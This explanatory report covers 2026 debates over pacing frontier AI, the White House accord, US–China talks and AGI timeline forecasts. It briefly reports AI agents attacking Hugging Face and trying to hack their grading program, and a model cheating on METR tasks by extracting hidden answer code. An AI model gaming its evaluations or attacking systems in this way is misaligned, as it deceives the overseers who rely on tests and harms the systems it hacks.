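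The signatories wanted an international effort because, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no company or country can slow things down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of a race see between countries. All the companies might prefer to slow down together, but any company that slowed down alone would lose out. An agreement that covered only American companies would leave the same problem between the US and China.

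The government had already delayed some models that year. Fortune reports that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks because of export controls, and OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. Officials could do this without any forecast of AGI. But a company can still use a model for its own research while the release is held back, and the signatories were worried about that internal use.

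### Amodei's forecast and the delay he wanted

Dario Amodei of Anthropic had long held short timelines and supported an American lead in AI. On September 12 he cited a short timeline as a reason to slow AI development.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His other reason for pacing AI development was a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

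He thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time to make the models safer. He had not seen the point of a pause in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The case for a slowdown, like the case for a national project, therefore depends on when dangerous AI will arrive. A delay now wastes time if dangerous AI is decades away, and there is no time to organise one if it is only weeks away.

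Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where competition law would otherwise forbid it.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

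According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, he set out four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. In the meantime, he wanted to keep China from overtaking the United States. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists three ways to do this: restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation.

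In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build AI first. He instead asked Congress for a speed limit that would bar any model much more capable than earlier ones from helping to build its successors for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already imposed a 14-day wait on itself.

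Amodei compares this rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. If a company needs six months to develop each new model, a 90-day wait lets its newest model help for only half of that time, though older models can still help throughout. But if the newest model could build a better one in a month, the wait would stretch the cycle from one month to about four. The rule would slow research most when automation made it fastest, so Congress could pass it without knowing when that would happen.

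Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By his figures, six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead.

### Whether a slowdown would give up the American lead

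A delay of one to two years is longer than the American lead, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, argues that slowing down alone is less likely to put the United States behind China than it seems, because Chinese developers would have less American work to follow. It estimates that they are 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow that work closely. It compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader, since they train on American models' answers, copy methods that American companies have already proved, and pick up ideas that leak out.

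ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In one, American companies wait longer to release new models. A six-month delay would leave Chinese developers without about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might stay the same or even grow. But the delay would not slow research inside the companies, so it would not provide the time that Amodei wants.

The other kind limits what the companies use, such as computing power or AI researchers, and ChinaTalk predicts that it would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it. For example, if a company loses half its computing power while training compute grows fourfold a year, it falls six months behind on compute. On Aschenbrenner's trend, better algorithms contribute about as much to capability as computing power does, so the company would fall only three or four months behind in capability. The true loss would be larger, because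 fewer chips also mean fewer experiments. If the government tightened the limit every year, the losses would add up.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks a slowdown that protects the US lead would be much too short. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, believes that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower progress. The United States has nowhere near that much of a lead, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to reach an agreement with China. If the Chinese government insisted on racing, he would resume, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing. Lifland and Amodei both expect dangerous AI soon, but they disagree on how much time safety research needs, and therefore on whether the United States can do without China's cooperation.

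The New Indian Express sees a contradiction in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It cites a mathematical model of a two-country race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to catch up. The sprint ends when the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting off its chips does not have that effect. The newspaper therefore thinks Amodei should have written more about sharing incident information with China. The result fits Katzke and Futerman's view that governments might hold back if they understood the danger, though a model cannot show what Chinese leaders would do.

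Amodei's speed limit would also be hard to verify abroad. He used the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the 1970s as his example. Those talks limited missiles, and The New Indian Express points out that satellites can count missiles but can't measure how fast AI improves itself.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, questions why the lead matters so much. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger "more asserted than demonstrated". He argues that Amodei does not explain how a somewhat better model would lead to military domination, or why factories, energy and alliances would count for so little. He also asks why the United States would still be able to control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

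Amodei has a financial interest in the rules he proposes. Anthropic was preparing to go public when he wrote the September essay. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, accused the company of trying to suppress competitors. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?* reports that Sacks said Anthropic's lobbyists wanted the rules to cover any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what the most advanced models use. That would include Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and a start-up that adapted an open-weight model of that size might have to follow all the rules. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei's essay called for the law to apply only to the leading companies. If Sacks is right, the lobbying contradicts the essay, but the technical case for a waiting period does not depend on which companies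 it covers.

### The White House Accord and a new name for AI

Trump had already refused to slow down. In May 2026 he cancelled the signing of an executive order on AI, saying that the United States was leading China and he did not want to endanger that lead. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) reports that he issued a revised order on June 2. After Amodei's first essay, Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Both men assumed that being first would be decisive, but neither said when the race would end.

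On September 29 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. Each company agreed to monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking other systems, have an internal team check these controls, let an independent outsider assess them, and put a board committee in charge. The accord is voluntary, though it says turning these steps into law "may make sense" later. It appoints no common auditor and sets no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

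The outside assessments resemble Amodei's first step, and he welcomed them. But the companies did not agree to limit the pace of development. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord therefore does not depend on an AGI forecast. A company should stop its models from hacking other people's computers whether AGI is two years away or fifty.

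On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order gives the new term the same meaning as the old one in federal law. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people, so the new term officially covers even a program that recommends films. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new legal definition, but only Congress can adopt it, and the order does not require him to publish the proposal.

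The change makes the government's aims harder to interpret, because under the order a plan to lead the world in superintelligence can mean a plan to sell more chatbots than China. Such a plan used to imply a belief that machines far more capable than people were possible, and probably close.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. The Greek technology site Infocom reports that he named four officials to lead it:

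- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who was also due to become the White House's AI coordinator;
- Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission;
- Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon;
- Scott Kupor, the head of the federal government's personnel office.

The Force's task is to keep the United States ahead in superintelligence while protecting Americans and improving their lives. It is meant to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public-interest and religious groups, and the operators of critical infrastructure. Trump did not explain what powers it would have over the companies. He came closest to a forecast when he said that many people consider superintelligence bigger than the Industrial Revolution or the internet, but he did not say who they were or when superintelligence would arrive.

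Clayton argued in an interview with the Wall Street Journal that leading the world in AI would help the United States deal with threats from its adversaries, and that both known and unknown risks increase when the country is not in the lead.

This is plausible for threats from other countries. A country with the best hacking model can find and repair weaknesses in its own systems before others can exploit them. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview gave defenders about five months before a Chinese open-weight model could build similar attack tools. The leading country may also discover a new danger first, which could be Clayton's point about unknown risks.

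Clayton's argument does not work for accidents caused by the leader's own models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, and China's position had nothing to do with the attack. If staying ahead means spending less time on testing, leading makes such accidents more likely. Aschenbrenner and Amodei had both treated a lead as time that the leader could spend on safety. Clayton's argument also requires the leader to be willing to use up its lead this way, because a lead alone does not make the leader's own models safer.

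The Force's stated task is coordination, the lightest form of national project, and it has no stated plan to build or buy anything. Even this classification is doubtful, because a national AGI project aims to reach AGI, and leading in "super intelligence" can now mean leading in AI generally. Clayton compared the Force's future methods to the risk models that banks developed with the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he used to chair. Such methods would make the Force more like a financial regulator than the Manhattan Project. Michael's office does have contracts and research money, so the administration could expand the Force into a larger programme.

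Federal ownership would go further than coordination. In June 2026 Puresource News, a small aggregator, reported that Trump had been interested in talking with the leaders of the largest AI companies about government stakes in their firms. Shares would give the public part of the profits and perhaps some influence, but the companies would still do the research and decide how fast to go. This would be very different from the project Aschenbrenner described, in which the laboratories merge at a secure site.

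Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed permanently outlawing superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Casar described the target as AI "too powerful for humans to control". Such a law would need its own definition of superintelligence, because a ban on "super intelligence" as the administration uses the term would cover all AI.

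### Talks with China

The United States and China agreed to talk about AI. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called an AI dialogue, with another exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026).

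The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a swarm like the one in July attacked Chinese computers, American officials could tell Beijing it was an accident. But the channel does not commit either side to slow down, and it is a smaller step than even the lowest of Amodei's four levels, a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. In his essay at the end of that month, Amodei praised the White House for the September hotline and for encouraging further cooperation, but mentioned no newer agreement. This is weak evidence that the Shenzhen meeting did not produce a major deal on AI.

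The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, wrote that Amodei's plan was meant to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The reaction is not surprising, since Amodei wanted to tighten chip controls while asking China to cooperate. It is also a reason to doubt that Beijing would accept limits on its own research as long as the controls remained.

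### Measures that cost little if the forecast is wrong

Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, took a middle position in August 2026. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they write that there is empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. They are less sure how much such automation would accelerate AI or whether it would be dangerous, and they are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm. They still want the government to prepare, because the danger could be serious and a public backlash could produce bad laws, such as broad bans on new data centres.

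If a slowdown became necessary, they would have the government define in advance the point at which automated research becomes too risky. A company that passed that point would have reasons to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading existing AI. For now, they recommend only measures that meet five conditions. A measure should target only work that could cause serious and irreversible harm, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and cost little or bring clear benefits even if the risk never appears. It should also not put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage or create a regulator that a few companies could easily misuse.

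This might appeal to people who disagree about timelines, because a cheap measure can be justified without a precise forecast. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reporting rule costs $100 million and would prevent $10 billion of damage if automated research turned out to be dangerous. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of that danger is above 1%, so somebody who puts the chance at 5% and somebody who puts it at 50% can both support it. If a crash programme costs $130 billion and would bring $500 billion of benefits if AGI came soon, the chance of AGI coming soon has to be above 26%, and two people with those same estimates for it would disagree about the programme.

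Fist and colleagues want companies to publish more about how far they have automated their research, and they want Congress to require companies to report how they manage the risks. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from July 2026, would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models that they use only internally. These disclosures would help test the forecast, which neither a crash programme nor a pause would do.

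Cheap measures may prove too weak if the fast forecast is right, because a government that had only gathered information would have only months to persuade companies to slow down. Fist and colleagues also want to extend the American lead over China while preparing to cooperate with it, which raises the same problem as Amodei's plan. They reply that a longer lead gives the United States more time to manage the risks and a stronger position in negotiations. They also recommend developing technology that would let countries verify each other's promises, which would be useful under almost any agreement.

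### Moving computing power from self-improvement to science

In Townhall, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, suggested a different use for the companies' chips. He cites an estimate that the leading developers use less than 40% of their computing power to run AI for users, and says the rest goes towards AI that builds its own successors. He wants Trump to arrange another accord, in which each company would promise at least 75% of its computing power to businesses, researchers and the public. Meta has already pledged to devote most of its computing power to serving people. Thayer also wants the Genesis Mission to cure cancer before Trump's term ends in January 2029.

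The idea has some of the advantages of a low-regret measure. It would reduce the amount of automated research, which may be dangerous, and patients and scientists would benefit even if that research proved safe. It would also give the public something in return for a technology that many people fear. Thayer cites a poll in which 63% thought the technology could destroy humanity.

But the pledge would slow AI less than it seems to. If users get 75% of the computing power instead of 40%, the share left for research and training falls from 60% to 25%. According to AI 2027's forecast, the leading company's computing power was growing about 3.4-fold a year, so in about nine months the 25% share would provide as much computing power as the 60% share had. After that, the company could do more research than before while keeping its promise. Thayer is also wrong to count everything except serving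 users as a race towards self-improvement, since companies also need training and experiments for ordinary products and safety.

The pledge would not guarantee more science either. A company could meet it by selling more coding assistants, and some of its customers could use those to build AI. Thayer thinks the evaluators already working inside the companies under the first accord could check compliance. But the accord requires only an independent outside assessment of safety controls, so the companies would have to agree to an audit of how they use their chips.

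The cancer deadline is the weakest part of the proposal. Thayer acknowledges that Richard Nixon's war on cancer and Joe Biden's Cancer Moonshot did not deliver a cure, but he believes that a lack of computing power, rather than of ideas, may now limit biomedical research. However, cancer is many diseases, and new drugs usually take about a decade to go from the laboratory to approval. A programme that aimed for better treatments by the mid-2030s could justify much of the same spending without promising a cure by 2029.

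## How the assumed arrival dates compare with the evidence in late 2026

Most proposals for a national AI effort since 2024 gave no date for AGI. The exceptions are Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay and remarks by the heads of the companies behind Stargate.

| Proposal | Proposed | Arrival date | Definition of AGI | Basis of the forecast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* | June 2024 | 2027 | Can fully do the work of an AI researcher | Trends in computing power and algorithms | No government project; his date has a year left to run |
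| Draft order by Trump's allies | July 2024 | None | None | None | Committed Trump to nothing |
| Congressional commission's AGI programme | November 2024 | None | As good as people in every cognitive domain, and better than the sharpest minds | None; Michael Kuiken argued from the risk of surprise | Congress has not created it |
| Biden's order on federal land | January 2025 | None, but sites were to open by the end of 2027 | None | None stated | Trump revoked it in July 2025; the sites are late |
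| Stargate | January 2025 | Son: "very, very soon"; Altman: probably by January 2029 | Altman: can do what very skilled people in important jobs do | Company heads' judgement | Under construction, with the largest campus due in 2032 |
| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | None | None | None | Led to the Genesis Mission, among other things |
| Genesis Mission | November 2025 | None, but research productivity is to double by about 2035 | None | None | 297 projects chosen, on a small budget |
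| Super Intelligence Force | October 2026 | None | "Super intelligence" has the legal meaning of AI | None | Four officials lead it, with no stated plan to build anything |

When AGI is defined as AI that outdoes professionals in every office job, panels of experts still expect it around the middle of the century. But in November 2026 a group of specialist forecasters predicted that AI would probably take over AI research in 2027, which is close to what Aschenbrenner meant by AGI.

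### Surveys of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from April and May 2026. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry and superforecasters. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

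The panellists forecast when more than half of them would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it did, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The figure of 2050 leaves out the one-in-five chance that AGI does not arrive this century. With that included, the experts' answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, reaching 50% only in the late 2050s. These estimates are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers.

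In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts ran a survey whose results depended heavily on the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the 2,778 respondents gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task. When asked about every occupation becoming fully automatable, they gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job. The 69-year gap between the 50% dates therefore reflects the wording of the questions more than the prospects for AI.

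The dates on Metaculus are earlier. According to its list of AGI questions from July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028, and about 1,900 expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The second question has stricter criteria, including that the system be able to assemble a model car.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of expert forecast, found that every group had moved its dates earlier in recent years. It also found that none of the forecasts was especially reliable, so they could not establish or rule out AGI arriving early.

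### Forecasts of automated research

The AI Futures Project forecasts narrower milestones. The first is an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which AI takes over its own development. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

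In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median arrival date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Coding agents had improved faster than the two forecasters had expected. Their forecasts changed little in August.

By then the AI Futures Project favoured a new forecasting method. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding at AGI companies twice as fast, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. He assumed that the speedup minus one, which starts at 1, doubles every five months. It would reach 19 after about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028.

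The inputs are uncertain. A METR study found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 gives May 2029. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time of 3.6 months, which, with Kokotajlo's other figures, gives November 2027.

The group also compares events with its scenario, *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They raised this figure to about 75% in July. At that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

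The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI says it is making "strong progress" towards its March 2028 target for an automated AI researcher. A target reflects a company's hopes as well as its expectations.

### METR's study of Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

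METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. One person's gain on a task does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who defended the redactions by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

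Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, brought their forecasts forward sharply. They now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that an AI better than top experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

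They estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. One way to get this figure is to write METR's doubling as 2^1 and attribute 80% of the exponent to AI, which gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Even in the fastest version of their August model, the chance of such a speedup by November was less than 4%. They now estimate that the superhuman researcher will arrive between February 2027 and mid-2028, depending on the method.

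Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest reason for the change, so the new dates depend heavily on one company's largely secret data. If the true acceleration is 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation puts AI's contribution at only about 1.2 times. They use that figure for May 2026 in one of their own calculations, so it is plausible. The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that higher spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of it.

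### Why the forecasts differ by decades

The expert panel was asked about every office job, while the AI Futures Project's earliest dates are for coding and AI research. An AI could do all of Anthropic's research and still be worse than a good tax lawyer or hospital administrator at their jobs. In principle, AI research could be automated in 2027 and AGI not arrive until 2050. But Lifland and colleagues expect automated researchers to soon produce an AI that can do nearly everything, possibly within the same year. Their main disagreement with people who expect AGI in 2050 may therefore be about what happens after AI research is automated.

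Definitions can also differ within a single publication. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a 90th-percentile standard in its main text, but in a footnote it describes its AGI question as being about the first commercial system to beat the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

The forecasts also depend on different conditions. AI Impacts told its respondents to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as technically possible. If governments adopt a speed limit like the one Dario Amodei proposed, AGI could arrive years after the date in that forecast without proving it wrong.

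Forecasts also become outdated quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, and the median expert answered 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The same experts did not expect AI to reach eight hours until 2030. If the task length doubles every four months, AI would have reached eight hours by about October 2026. The experts may have underestimated progress on METR's tasks, but that does not show they are wrong about AGI, which requires much more than software skills.

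### METR's time horizons

METR's measurements matter to many of these forecasts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task. Training a simple classifier takes about 45 minutes, for example, and training a robust image model takes about four hours. METR then fits a curve that predicts how likely a model is to succeed at tasks of a given length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

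*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025), and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's January 2026 table gives a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the current doubling time is 4 to 4.5 months.

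Progress on other measures has sped up as well. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted several curves to each of four measures and tested how well the curves predicted data held back from the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to reasoning models.

The newest time horizons are much less certain than the older ones. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so METR had too few failures to find the model's upper limit. In January, METR (2026) had increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But only five take 16 hours or more, and METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours.

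Cheating also makes the horizon hard to measure. In June METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. METR considered neither value reliable. At one doubling every four months, going from the lower value to the higher one would take about 18 months.

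In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten working days. The tasks included a test of conceptual reasoning and a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model quickly.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

Even an accurate time horizon covers only certain kinds of work. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a computer could score every task in the original test, so the tasks required little judgement. No task involved other AI agents, and few penalized mistakes. Witkin concludes that the results are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That goes too far, because the rise in the time horizon coincided with a real change in how people program. Anthropic's coding agent was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release.

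METR has since tried to measure judgement too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, presents an updated test with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, progress on tasks that a computer can check was still exponential. But METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

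METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

Companies have also begun to publish how well AI performs on their own employees' work. The technology writer Ramez Naam used these results in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to estimate the length of task that AI completes with 80% success. His estimate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's test were 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure.

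Some of this difference comes from how people measure the length of a task. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and Naam notes that a specialist in the field may be up to ten times as fast. That would reduce the gap at OpenAI from 33-fold to about threefold. More importantly, he finds that OpenAI's real-work figure grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend. If that continues, the gap will widen. However, four months is a short period, and employees may give AI different kinds of tasks as it improves.

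### AGI by 2027

In April 2026 Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year. Mythos Preview, released that month, had a horizon of about three hours. A working year is roughly 2,000 hours, so the horizon would have to double a little more than nine times. That would take until about May 2029 at four months per doubling, or until July 2028 at METR's doubling time of 89 days.

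On a steady trend, AI would therefore not reach the required level by 2027, even in coding alone. AGI as Aschenbrenner defines it would arrive by then only if progress accelerated further, probably because AI was doing more of the research. METR found signs of this at Anthropic, so 2027 is a more credible date than it was at the start of the year. But an AI researcher also has to decide which experiments are worth running, and METR's November results suggest that models are still weak at this.

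The time horizons offer much less support for 2027 under the broader definitions. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in 2025 that people had misread METR's study as predicting AGI within five years. The study measured software tasks, so its trend cannot show when AI will be able to run a school or negotiate a treaty. Altman's January 2029 date is easier to defend, partly because his definition requires only that AI can do the work of very skilled people in important jobs.

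### Whether AGI has already arrived

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and within days people were arguing about whether it was AGI. The Spanish-language outlet Expansión headlined an article "AGI has arrived", but also reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed.

Much of the excitement came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. The best AI score was about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test. ARC Prize uses the lower score for comparisons with other models and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

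The higher score is a fair measure of what the whole system can do, because a customer can use the model with whatever software works best. The lower score is better for judging how much of that ability comes from the model. Neither score shows that Astra can do a lawyer's or a researcher's job.

Marcus had objected to broad conclusions from narrow tests before. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he praised the care METR took over its 2025 study but thought its premise was flawed. He found it strange to rate a problem's difficulty by how long people take to solve it. One task, writing code to process payments in several currencies and time zones, took human experts almost 24 hours on average. A problem can take a person that long because it has many small steps, which may not be hard for a computer.

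Some people doubt that the term AGI is still useful. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reports Henry Papadatos of the French organisation SaferAI as saying that the term made sense when AI systems could only play chess or Go, but means less now that they are fairly general.

The lack of an agreed test for AGI is a practical problem for a national project. Everyone at the first atomic test in July 1945 could see that the bomb worked. But under the congressional commission's definition of AGI, a contractor could deliver a system like Astra and claim payment by pointing to the 99.9%, and officials could refuse to pay because the system could not do their jobs.

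Congress could write a test into the law, but the test may soon become outdated. If Congress had chosen ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the project might have been declared a success six months later without producing anything that replaced a skilled worker. Congress could instead appoint a panel of judges, much as the Forecasting Research Institute relies on a majority of its panellists. Judges could consider new evidence, but the company, the Pentagon and the White House would all have reasons to pressure them.

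The AI Futures Project's definitions suggest a more practical standard, which is whether a company would rather give up its human researchers than its AI. This is closer to what Aschenbrenner cared about, but outsiders would need access to the company's records and staff to judge it. METR had such access at Anthropic for 11 weeks, and it still could only estimate that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3 to 3. American officials would know far less about a Chinese laboratory, so they might be unable to tell whether China had reached AGI first.
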